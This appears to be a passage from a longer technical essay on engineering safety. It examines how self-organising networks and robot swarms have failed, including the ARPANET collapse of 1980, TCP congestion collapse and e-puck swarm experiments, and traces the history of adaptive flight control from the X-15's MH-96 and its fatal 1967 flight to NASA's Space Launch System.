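In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use. The York researchers Weeks, Stepney and Polack also treat the gap as a problem to solve. In *Neutral Emergence*, they ask how designers could argue that an emergent system is fit for certification, and Stepney and colleagues believe that principled engineering of such systems is possible. Their work supports the claim about derivation, but they do not conclude that engineers should abandon emergent designs.

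A design can also go from "not shown to be safe" to "shown to be safe" without changing, if engineers get a better way to assess it. If the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps its draft scope, they will have a recognised way to assess some AI that the 2010 edition discourages.

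## How self-organising networks and robot swarms have failed

One argument for self-organising designs is that they degrade gracefully because they have no single point of failure. This argument does not depend on deriving the behaviour of the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) observe in *Safety in Numbers* that papers on robot swarms often assert this robustness but seldom support it with analysis.

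Arithmetic supports the claim. Suppose a job needs eight robots, and each has a 5% chance of failing during it. A team of exactly eight succeeds only if every robot survives, a probability of 0.95^8, or 66%. A team of ten can lose two. The chance that none fails is 59.9%, that exactly one fails 31.5%, and that exactly two fail 7.5%, so the team succeeds 98.8% of the time (the rounded figures add up to slightly more). Two spare robots cut the risk of failure from about 1 in 3 to about 1 in 90.

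This assumes that robots fail independently and that a failed robot merely stops helping. Suppose that each robot also has a 0.01 probability of developing a rarer fault that makes it hold all the others in place. The probability that no robot has this fault is 0.99^10, or 90%, in a swarm of ten, and 0.99^100, or 37%, in a swarm of a hundred. Adding robots therefore makes the swarm more likely to be held in place, even though it protects against robots that merely stop helping. Computer networks and robot swarms have had faults of both kinds.

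### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

The ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, had no central controller choosing routes. Each router regularly sent out reports on its own lines, passed on other routers' reports, and worked out routes from the reports it received. On 27 October 1980 the network became unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981) explains the failure in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*.

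Each router numbered its reports in order from 0 to 63, then started again at 0. When another router received a report, it compared the number with that of the last report it had accepted from the same source. If the new report was later, the router stored it and sent it to all its neighbours. Otherwise it discarded it. Because the numbering restarted, a later report could have a smaller number, so a report essentially counted as later if its number was no more than 32 steps ahead, which is half the cycle.

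Router 29 was losing bits, so that a 1 in its memory sometimes became a 0. Its neighbour, router 50, was also malfunctioning. Rosen infers that one of them resent a single report from router 50, numbered 44, first with one bit missing and then with two. Three versions of the report were now in circulation:

| Number | In binary | Counted as later than |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 | 40, because it is 4 steps ahead |
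| 40 | 101000 | 8, because it is 32 steps ahead |
| 8 | 001000 | 44, because it is 28 steps ahead, going past zero |

Whichever of the three reports a router had stored, one of the other two counted as later, so the router accepted it and passed it on. The reports therefore circulated indefinitely. They filled the routers' memory and took up so much processing time that routers could not exchange the short messages confirming that a line was working. As a result, the routers declared good lines dead.

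The designers had tried to prevent this. No router could send more than a dozen reports a minute, and a report normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second, so reports 8 and 40 should never have existed together. A checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents, would reveal any change to a report as it travelled between routers. But routers rebuilt a report from a table in memory before resending it, and the table had no checksum. The hardware could check its own memory, but the operators had switched this off because most of the alarms were false and each one halted the router until somebody visited it.

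Engineers restarted some of the routers in their own building. These worked until they rejoined the network, when their neighbours sent them the bad reports again. Restarting every router at the same moment would have cleared the problem. The engineers found a remedy within an hour, which was to make every router ignore reports from router 50. Getting this instruction to the routers took several more hours, because the control centre could reach them only through the failed network.

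Router 50 was down throughout the outage. The network could run without it, which fits the claim, but failed because it had no defence against three messages carrying that router's number.

Rosen's team planned to change the rule so that a number exactly 32 steps ahead no longer counted as later. The change would break the circle of 8, 40 and 44, but Rosen warned that related problems could still arise. For example, 0, 21 and 42 would also form a circle under the new rule. Rosen also wanted a more general safeguard, an alarm that would take a router out of service if any one process used too much of the router's capacity.

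Two routers had broken, so this was not purely an interaction failure. But the others spread the fault by following their rules. They all ran the same rule, which made it a shared cause, like the one behind the failure of both coolant pumps. Rosen calls network-wide disturbances extremely unusual, with none in the previous several years, so the outage does not show that such networks fail often.

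### The congestion collapse of 1986

The internet's next famous failure happened without any broken hardware. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) traces the collapse to how computers retransmitted data.

Computers on the internet send data in packets. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender resends a packet if it waits too long for an acknowledgement. When the network is busy, packets queue at the routers and acknowledgements come back late. Senders then resend packets that are only delayed, and the duplicates make the queues longer. The same loop occurred in AWS's server-management software in 2025.

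The TCP standard suggested waiting about twice the average round-trip time before resending an unacknowledged packet. Jacobson calculates that this works only while the network carries less than about 30% of its capacity. At 75%, round-trip times can vary by a factor of 16. The network's lines filled with duplicate packets. If the network had degraded gracefully, it would have kept delivering about as much data as its lines could carry, with a smaller share for each user.

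Jacobson and a colleague, Mike Karels, changed the rules that senders followed. The main changes were these:

- A sender starts with one packet in transit and adds another for each acknowledgement, so the number doubles with every round trip.
- It measures how much round-trip times vary, as well as their average, and waits longer when they vary more.
- When a packet is lost, the sender halves the number it aims to keep in transit. While none are lost, it adds one packet per round trip.

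The halving matters because queues grow exponentially once a network is congested, and senders have to back off at least as fast. The increases are small because overloading a network is easy and recovering from an overload is slow. Jacobson tested the rules with four pairs of computers sharing a link that could carry 25 kilobytes of data per second:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Packets that were repeats | 4,000 of 11,000 | 89 of 8,281 |
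| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Capacity lost | About 6 kilobytes per second | Almost none |

The repair added no central controller and did not change the routers. It is still in use, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history from an American research network. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later versions in which senders also treat growing delays as a sign of congestion, so they can slow down before packets are lost.

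This is good evidence that engineers can fix a self-organising system by changing a local rule, although they had to understand the whole system to find the right one. Jacobson started from the principle that a new packet should enter the network only when an old one leaves, and used it to work out what each sender should do.

Senders following local rules can keep total traffic within the network's capacity, but Jacobson says that they cannot ensure fair shares, because only the routers where streams of traffic meet have enough information. The rules also depend on cooperation, because a sender that never slows down can take capacity from those that do. Jacobson hoped that routers would eventually respond by dropping most of that sender's packets.

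### Emergent misbehaviour

In a 2006 paper, Mogul named failures like these "emergent misbehaviour", meaning unwanted behaviour of a whole system that nobody could predict by analysing anything smaller than the whole. One example in the paper is London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed when crowds walked across it.

Some readers doubt that the term adds anything. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews of the paper, argues that ants act without any view of the whole but programmers usually have one, so programmers who fail to predict what their software will do have simply written a bug. The ARPANET fault fits this description well, since changing one symbol in the definition of "later" would have prevented it. But the term is still useful for planning tests. A tester could have checked any one router against its rule and found nothing wrong, because the reports could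 circulate only if at least two routers passed them back and forth.

In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby also suspects that most such failures are merely unexpected, but allows that treating them as a separate kind may help. Rushby notes that most of Mogul's computing examples involve slow or unfair service rather than outright failure. This matters for the claim about graceful degradation because a system can keep running and still be almost useless, as the link at Berkeley was in 1986.

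Some of these failures start without a broken part or an overload. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, study what happens when independent programs choose between resources using out-of-date information. Suppose 100 programs share two servers, and each program receives figures showing how busy the servers were a minute ago. If 40 were using the first server and 60 the second, all 100 now choose the first. A minute later, the figures show that the second is empty, and all 100 move there. Each choice is sensible, but one server is always overloaded and the other idle. As one remedy, Klein and colleagues propose selectively giving out some misinformation, which can help because programs that receive different figures no longer all move together.

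### Which faults harm a swarm

Researchers can test the claim more directly with a robot swarm, because they can break the robots on purpose. Winfield and Nembrini began with a failure modes and effects analysis of a swarm that stays together, travels to a beacon and surrounds it. Such a swarm might one day contain an oil spill. Each robot broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours by short-range radio, and turns back if it seems to be losing contact with the group.

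They considered six faults, each in a small number of robots, which they put at under 5% of the swarm:

| Fault | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | Serious whenever the swarm has to move |
| Radio | Minor: the robot wanders off |
| Collision sensors | Minor: the robot may hit an obstacle or the target |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control system | At worst, the same as motor failure |
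| Everything | None, apart from the loss of the robot |

A robot that loses all power disrupts a swarm less than one that loses only its motors. The other robots steer round the unpowered robot as an obstacle. A robot without working motors stays in radio contact, so the others still treat it as a member of the group and try to stay near it, which can slow the swarm or stop it completely.

Winfield and Nembrini checked each fault against five behaviours of the swarm, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, six were serious, nine were minor and 15 had no effect. They concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for robustness, provided designers add protection against partial failures. But these counts are not weighted by how often each fault occurs, and they expected the motor drive to be the robot's least reliable part. The serious combinations may therefore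 account for far more than a fifth of actual faults.

The analysis also leaves out design errors, which Winfield and Nembrini say need separate study. Identical robots run identical software, as the ARPANET's routers did, so one software error can affect the whole swarm. Winfield and Nembrini's argument that a swarm has no common point of failure because it is fully distributed therefore holds only for its hardware.

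They also wrote a formula for the reliability of a swarm of N robots, (1 − p)^N − q^N, where p is the chance that a robot's motors fail and q is the chance that it dies completely. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.1, reliability is highest with three or four robots, at about 99.6%, and falls to 90.5% with a hundred. The formula assumes that one working robot can do the job, which is untrue of this swarm, so it shouldn't be used to choose the number of robots. But it does show that as a swarm grows, even a very rare anchoring fault eventually outweighs the benefit of more spares.

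### Experiments with ten robots

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the prediction on ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots. The swarm had to move towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light was reaching it, but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference made the group drift towards the beacon. The effect needed at least five robots, so it was a property of the group.

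The researchers disabled one or two robots during a run and timed how long the swarm took to leave them behind. They did ten runs of each kind:

| Failed robots | Average time to leave them behind (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 |
| One, completely dead | 387 |
| Two, completely dead | 453 |
| One, motors only | 879 |
| Two, motors only | 1,279, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

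One robot that had failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is less than the usual variation between runs. One robot with failed motors but working sensors more than doubled the time the swarm took. It continued to flash the infrared signal that robots used to find one another, so its neighbours kept turning back towards it. In one run a healthy robot stayed behind, circling the faulty one. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs and left up to three healthy robots behind in the others. Ten runs are too few to give a precise failure rate (the results are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%), but the swarm never broke down when all its faulty robots had failed completely.

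In the experiments, the real swarm always escaped from a single anchored robot, although one such fault was always fatal in the arithmetic at the start of this section. The danger was that more robots would fail before the swarm escaped.

Bjerknes and Winfield built this into a model of larger swarms. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to leave a faulty robot behind grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. They assumed that a swarm can cope if no more than a tenth of its robots fail during that time, and that a robot works for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from earlier records of 13 robots. Working through the model gives these results:

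| Robots | Time to escape (minutes) | Chance that a given robot fails in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Chance that it copes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 3% | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 | 6% | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 | 11% | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 | 26% | 10 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

A swarm of 40 robots can be expected to have between four and five failures in the time it takes to escape one failure, and it can tolerate four. But if the robots last 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm of 70 is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 was before.

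The exact sizes are doubtful because the model treats every failure as the harmful kind, and the limit of one robot in ten comes from experiments with only ten robots. But the general trend depends only on the assumptions that a larger swarm has more failures per hour and takes longer to escape each one.

Bjerknes and Winfield limit their conclusion about reliability to teamwork, meaning tasks the robots cannot do alone. If each robot can work alone, as when a group picks up litter, an immobile robot need not hold the others back. They also argue, correctly, that one counterexample is enough to show that swarms are not robust by default.

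### Research since 2025

Bjerknes and Winfield proposed giving swarms something like an immune system, in which robots detect and isolate faulty neighbours. According to *Bugs with Features* (2025), most models of collective motion still treat every detectable robot as healthy, so one fault can spread through local interactions and halt the swarm. Having robots report their own condition may not help, because a stuck robot can keep broadcasting normally. The robots in the paper instead watch their neighbours and ignore any that move too slowly.

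When a swarm ignores its faulty robots, they no longer hold it back, but it has fewer robots to work with. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that this is a problem on long missions that need a minimum number of robots. It reports that gradual wear is one of the most common causes of failure, and argues for predicting faults instead of waiting for them.

Intermittent faults, which come and go, are harder to catch. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, a 2025 paper, found no earlier methods for detecting and recovering from them in swarms. Its method lets the robots form a temporary hierarchy in which some briefly coordinate the others. Earlier experiments suggested that this need not create a single point of failure. Still, the use of a hierarchy implies that purely local rules may be too slow for some faults.

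Dead robots can also cause harm. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025) deals with robots that work in crowded, narrow spaces without central control or direct communication. In a tunnel, the other robots may not be able to get past one that has stopped.

Many tests still leave out the most damaging faults. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a control method called PhySwarm and tests it with some robots disabled. In a search-and-rescue task, the remaining robots took over the work of the failed ones. But the failed robots simply stopped contributing, and according to the paper, the tests do not guarantee worst-case performance. The result adds evidence that swarms can tolerate robots that stop working, which was already the strongest part of the claim that they are safe.

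Harwell and Gini measure robustness in more detail, scoring a swarm's tolerance of changes in the number of robots separately from its tolerance of noisy sensors and motors, so that a good score on one cannot hide a poor score on the other.

### When the claim holds

A self-organising system degrades gracefully if its parts fail independently, the failed parts stop sending signals, the working parts can bypass them, and enough parts remain to do the job. Many ordinary breakdowns meet these conditions, and in those cases having no central controller is an advantage.

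The claim fails when a broken part continues to affect the others. The ARPANET's routers kept passing on messages from a router that was down, and the e-pucks kept returning to a robot that could not move. A system without a centre may survive the loss of any single part, yet hundreds of its parts could each stop it by malfunctioning. The claim also fails when the rule that all the parts follow is faulty, as in 1986, because every part then makes matters worse at the same time and spare parts do not help.

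Designers can sometimes make a harmful fault harmless by having a part shut itself down when it detects an error. Rosen expected the next generation of ARPANET routers to do this when they found memory errors they could not correct. But a check that gives many false alarms removes healthy parts, and operators may switch it off, as they did before the 1980 collapse. Shutting down is also safe only if the other parts don't have the same fault at the same time. Ariane 5 lost both of its reference units because they had the same fault and each shut itself down.

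The claim that a system "degrades gracefully" is too vague to test until someone specifies which faults the system must survive and how much performance it may lose. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) specify both for a swarm that would fetch and store coats in a public cloakroom. If half the robots lose half their wheel motors, the number of robots standing still must rise by less than 10%.

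## Adaptive control and the reasons engineers came to distrust it

Robot swarms have failed mostly in laboratories. Adaptive controllers, which change their own settings while they run, have flown since the 1950s, so engineers have a longer and grimmer record of their failures. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, notes that some practitioners regard the technology with "an attitude of distrustfulness", and argues that this distrust is justified. The case against adaptive control rests on a fatal crash and on instabilities that can be derived in a few lines of algebra, whereas the general argument against relying on emergent behaviour concerns what engineers cannot derive.

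### The X-15's controller

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to about 14 kilometres and released. Three of them made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching heights of up to 108 kilometres. At the highest altitudes, the control surfaces have almost no air to push against. Lower down, at several times the speed of sound, a small movement of them has a large effect. A gain that suits one condition is therefore wrong for the other. On two of the aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell, which set them automatically.

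NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the principle. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The MH-96 compared this with the aircraft's actual rate, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the control surfaces to match. In any loop of this kind the correction arrives slightly late. If the gain is high enough, each late correction overshoots and produces a larger one in the opposite direction. Engineers call the gain at which this starts the critical gain, and usually stay well below it. The MH-96 stayed as close to it as possible:

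1. A filter picked out the frequency at which the loop would begin to oscillate.
2. A circuit measured the size of the oscillation at that frequency and compared it with a fixed threshold.
3. If the oscillation was smaller than the threshold, the gain went up. If it was larger, the gain went down.

The result was a small, self-sustaining oscillation of steady size, called a limit cycle. Suppose the aircraft climbs until its control surfaces have a tenth of their former effect. The oscillation fades, the gain rises about tenfold, and the oscillation returns. The aircraft then responds to the stick much as before, without anyone having to measure the airspeed or work out the aerodynamics in advance. Near the top of the flight, where even the maximum gain was not enough, small rocket thrusters took over. The MH-96 switched them on based on the gain.

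All of this depended on the size of the oscillation being a reliable guide to the gain. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways it could be wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contained some of the frequency that the filter let through, so they could push the gain down when it was already low enough. A large, slowly changing signal could drive the electronics to their limit, where a small oscillation on top of it no longer showed, and the gain would rise past its critical value. The oscillation then grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, and it continued at that size.

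The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll. On two flights the pitch axis took up all the available control, and the pilot briefly could not control roll.

The MH-96 nevertheless did well on most of its 65 flights. NASA counted two persistent faults that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the fixed-gain X-15s in dense air and clearly better during re-entry. But according to Thompson and Welsh, newcomers sometimes felt that the system, rather than the pilot, was flying the aircraft. They usually came to appreciate it, though some distrusted it again after being "bitten".

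### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 on its 65th flight, with a planned height of 76 kilometres and a full schedule of experiments. One experiment used a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers had not required environmental tests for such equipment, because they did not consider it critical to the flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what happened:

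| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | At about 27 kilometres, the probe's motor starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight data computer and the instruments |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment and banks too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have cut out |
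| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to the left-hand stick, which controls the thrusters directly |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports that he is in a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, swinging the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second |
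| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams was killed. The electrical noise had repeatedly driven the gains below their critical values and slowed their recovery. Because the thrusters depended on the gains, Adams had only intermittent control in thin air. Barshi and colleagues find that after changing sticks, he also responded to his main attitude instrument as if it were in the other of its two modes. Ground controllers had seen erratic data since the arcing began. At 10:33:25, 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, they told him he was a little high but in "real good shape".

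### What destroyed the aircraft

The limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin.

Older research nevertheless treats the controller as central to the accident. In the 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effect in one of the tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive from which the MH-96 could not recover it. The researchers concluded that the MH-96's gains were inadequate for so large a change. When they replaced it with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the same manoeuvre. Among other improvements, the new controller calculated how much of the error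 arose because a surface had reached the end of its travel, and did not adapt to that part. They wrote that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have been safe, "without a single exception".

That conclusion goes further than the simulation can support. The simulation assumed the 80% loss and did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues stated that no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight that included the gains. A controller that can cope with a weak tail surface might still fail if electrical noise corrupted its circuits. The later journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

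NASA re-examined the X-15 Flight 3-65 accident in 2014. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss to interactions among electrical, flight control and instrument failures, and to oversights in the design of the pilot's controls and displays.

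Barshi and colleagues, drawing on the same reanalysis, give the most specific verdict. They conclude that the arcing probe precipitated the accident and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the MH-96, whose limit cycle overloaded the structure. Adams was supposed to switch the system off when he changed to the left-hand stick, and they think doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. According to NASA's 1971 account, which differs slightly on the last step, the saturated controller could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, and these motions overloaded the airframe.

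The adaptive controller worsened an emergency it had not started by responding to electrical noise, and then it probably destroyed the aircraft, which had just come out of its spin. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but they had not anticipated that a probe nobody considered critical could lead to this limit cycle.

The accident record alone is not enough to show that the adaptive aircraft was more dangerous than the other two. It made 65 of the 199 flights, so if every flight had carried the same risk, there was about a 1 in 3 chance that it would have the programme's one fatal accident. The failure mechanism is better evidence against the MH-96. Researchers later found other failure mechanisms that did not need a faulty probe.

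### The MIT rule

The MIT rule, one of the earliest methods of adaptive control, was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. It suits a system (engineers call it the plant) whose behaviour is known except for how strongly it responds to its input. A reference model calculates what the output should be, and the rule adjusts the controller's gain in the direction that reduces the squared difference between that and the actual output.

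Suppose the plant responds to a command through two gradual lags in a row, each with a time constant of one second, and that the correct gain is 1. The reference is a constant R and the output is y. The MIT rule changes the gain at a rate of −γR(y − R), so the gain falls when the output is too high. The engineer chooses γ to set the speed of adaptation.

The trouble is that the output reflects the gain of a second or two ago. If the gain changes slowly, this hardly matters. If it changes quickly, it has already gone too far by the time the output shows the effect, much as a person adjusting a slow shower ends up alternately scalded and frozen. A standard stability test on these equations shows that the gain settles only if γR² is less than 2. With γ set to 0.6:

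| Reference R | γR² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | The gain settles |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | The gain settles after more oscillation |
| 2 | 2.4 | The oscillation grows |

The plant and the controller are the same in every row, and only the requested output increases. An engineer who tested the system at 1 and 1.5 might reasonably have approved it, which helps to explain why Anderson calls the rule's failure unpredictable.

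The remedy is to adapt much more slowly than the plant responds. Cutting γ to 0.06 makes the rule stable up to a reference of about 5.8. But at a reference of 1, the gain then takes about 15 seconds to close two-thirds of the gap to its correct value. That may be fine for a chemical process that changes over hours, but it may be too slow for an aircraft. On Flight 3-65, the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

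### Bursting

A controller that adapts slowly can also work perfectly for a long time and then briefly become unstable. Engineers call this bursting. It affects controllers that continually estimate the plant's properties and calculate their commands from the estimates.

One example is a plant whose output y changes at a rate of −cy + bu, where u is the command. The true values of b and c are both 1, but the controller has to estimate them. With the controller running, an error changes in proportion to e^(pt), where p is called the closed-loop pole. Errors fade if p is negative and grow if it is positive. The designer wants them to fade at a rate d of 5, which means a pole of −5.

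To get it, the controller sets u to (5r − (5 − C)y)/B, where r is the reference and B and C are its estimates of b and c. If both estimates are 1, the output changes at a rate of 5(r − y), as intended.

If the reference stays constant for a long time, the output settles at the reference, and the command needed to hold it there equals the output. The controller can then determine only that b divided by c is 1. Estimates of 1 for both b and c fit the data perfectly, but so do estimates of 0.5 for both, or −0.5 for both. Small amounts of noise can make the two estimates drift together, and nothing in the data corrects the drift.

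While the estimates stay equal, the output changes at a rate of (5/B)(r − y), so the pole is −5/B:

| Both estimates | Pole | Effect on a small error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | It falls by 99% in about a second |
| 0.5 | −10 | It fades twice as fast |
| −0.5 | +10 | It grows tenfold about every quarter of a second |

An operator would see nothing wrong while the estimates drifted from 1 to 0.5, because the output would still match the reference. The system would even correct small errors faster than before. Once the estimates turn negative, the controller pushes the output the wrong way and it runs away. This violent movement finally contains information about b and c separately, so the estimates return to about 1, the controller works again, and the next drift can begin. (A real machine would probably misbehave before the estimates reached zero. At 0.05, the feedback is already 25 times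 as strong as the designer intended.)

Something similar had happened on the X-15. NASA found that slack in the control linkages kept the MH-96 from detecting small movements of the surfaces. During quiet periods the gain drifted above its critical value, and the pilot's controls shook briefly when a larger movement took up the slack. The MH-96 did not estimate b and c, so this was not bursting in the strict sense, but in both cases the controller became badly adjusted because the signals it relied on varied too little.

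One cure is a richer signal. If the reference varies, the output might at some moment be 1 while the command is 2. The true plant then changes at a rate of 1, whereas estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 predict a rate of 0.5, and the controller uses the difference to correct them. But this means deliberately disturbing a system that is running smoothly, which might be unwelcome on an airliner carrying passengers. Designers can instead switch adaptation off when the signals carry too little information, or confine the estimates to a range they know to be safe. Limiting both estimates to between 0.5 and 2 would keep the pole in this example between −10 and −2.5 while they stayed equal.

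### The Rohrs counterexample

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer's model of the plant had the right form, even if its parameters were unknown. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT examined what happened when the model omitted part of the plant's behaviour.

Their plant behaved mostly like a first-order lag, described by the equation in the bursting example with b equal to 2 and c equal to 1. It also had a much faster response that the model omitted. Real machines usually have similar fast responses, such as the bending of a tail surface.

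If a controller feeds the output back with a gain k, the simplified model has its pole at −(1 + 2k), so errors fade faster as the gain rises and the loop is stable for every positive gain. When the fast response that this model omits is included, the loop becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17. A controller designed from the simplified model could raise the gain past this limit, because the limit doesn't appear in the model.

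The adaptive rule can also raise the gain towards that point without a large disturbance. In a common version, the gain k changes at a rate of γ times the output times the error. When the reference is zero, the error equals the output in size, and the rate is γy². This is never negative, so any ripple in the measured output raises the gain permanently. If γ is 1 and the ripple has a steady amplitude of 0.5, y² averages 0.125, and the gain climbs from 1 to 17 in just over two minutes. A reference signal of the wrong frequency can have the same effect, because at about 16 radians per second the omitted dynamics reverse the plant's response, and the rule adjusts the gain in the wrong direction.

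Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use such algorithms with confidence in practical designs. Anderson describes this as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and objects that the general conclusion did not follow. The examples show that the proofs did not cover realistic plants. But the examples depend on a controller that never stops adapting, has no limit on its gain, and responds to signals at frequencies where its model is wrong. A designer can change each of these. In the example, a ceiling of 10 on k would stop the slow climb to instability.

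Anderson is right about the logic, but the remedy works only if the designer knows roughly what the model omits. A ceiling of 10 is safe because the true limit is 17, and the designer needs that knowledge to choose it. The X-15's engineers learned of one omission only shortly before the MH-96 was due to fly, when a different control system on the X-15 made the tail surfaces resonate. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so its designers added a filter to block the resonant frequency. The filter introduced a delay, which made the limit cycles worse, and they had to lower the whole range of permitted gains.

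### The Space Launch System

NASA returned to adaptive control for the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that carries its Artemis missions towards the Moon. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists three rockets lost in the 1990s that such a controller might have saved. One was a Conestoga in 1995, whose designers had misjudged the frequency at which it would bend. Its steering went into a sustained oscillation, called a limit cycle, and used up the hydraulic fluid that moved the nozzle. Fixed controllers can oscillate too, and rejecting adaptation does not remove the danger of a wrong model.

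Jeb Orr worked on the 2014 reanalysis of the X-15 accident and helped to design the SLS controller, so he had unusual expertise and a professional interest in how people understood the accident. Orr and VanZwieten explain that many adaptive methods are impractical for high-risk vehicles because engineers either cannot analyse their stability or cannot relate the analysis to traditional requirements. Their own method, like the X-15's, adjusts a single gain.

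The SLS has an ordinary controller that follows a preset schedule of gains. The adaptive part multiplies that controller's command by a number that is normally 1. A mismatch between the rocket's motion and a reference model raises the multiplier, which makes the steering more responsive. Rapid oscillation in the steering commands lowers it, an idea that the designers took from the X-15 and another aircraft of the early 1960s, the X-20. Early versions limited the multiplier to between 0.5 and 2. With invented values for the two signals, it works like this:

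| Increase from mismatch | Decrease from oscillation | 1 + increase − decrease | After limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A filter then smooths the result so the multiplier cannot jump. The version that flew used the same sum and also had upper and lower limits.

The MH-96 continually adjusted its gain to stay near the edge of oscillation, whereas the SLS multiplier stays near 1 unless something is wrong. The multiplier returns to 1 when both signals fade, so it does not drift during calm periods as the estimates do in bursting. Its limits prevent it from growing without bound, the problem Rohrs described. Under runtime assurance, a monitor would switch control to a verified backup in an emergency. The SLS design instead keeps the ordinary controller in use throughout, and the adaptive part strengthens or weakens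 its commands.

The early limits reflected a common requirement among launch vehicle engineers that a control loop remain stable if its gain doubles or halves. The multiplier could use all of that allowance but no more. If a damaged rocket needed three times the normal response, a multiplier limited to 2 could not supply it. A rocket that only just met the requirement would have no margin left with the multiplier at either limit.

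Even this simple design was hard to verify. Engineers usually simulate many launches with random variations, but the ordinary controller copes with those variations, so the adaptive part barely acts. NASA spent two years on additional analysis. Engineers proved stability for a modified version of the parts that raise the multiplier and return it to 1, and the SLS programme changed the design to match. They knew of no way to prove stability for the part that lowers the multiplier, so they relied on an approximate method. They also checked whether any variation of the gain within its limits could make the rocket unstable, and ran simulations designed to break the controller. On average, the loop could tolerate a gain error about 1.8 times as large with the adaptive part as without it before losing stability.

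In 2013, NASA installed the control software for its Space Launch System rocket on an F/A-18 jet and flew 95 trajectories that imitated a launch. In further tests, the adaptive part of the software suppressed a vibration of the jet's structure that engineers had deliberately made unstable.

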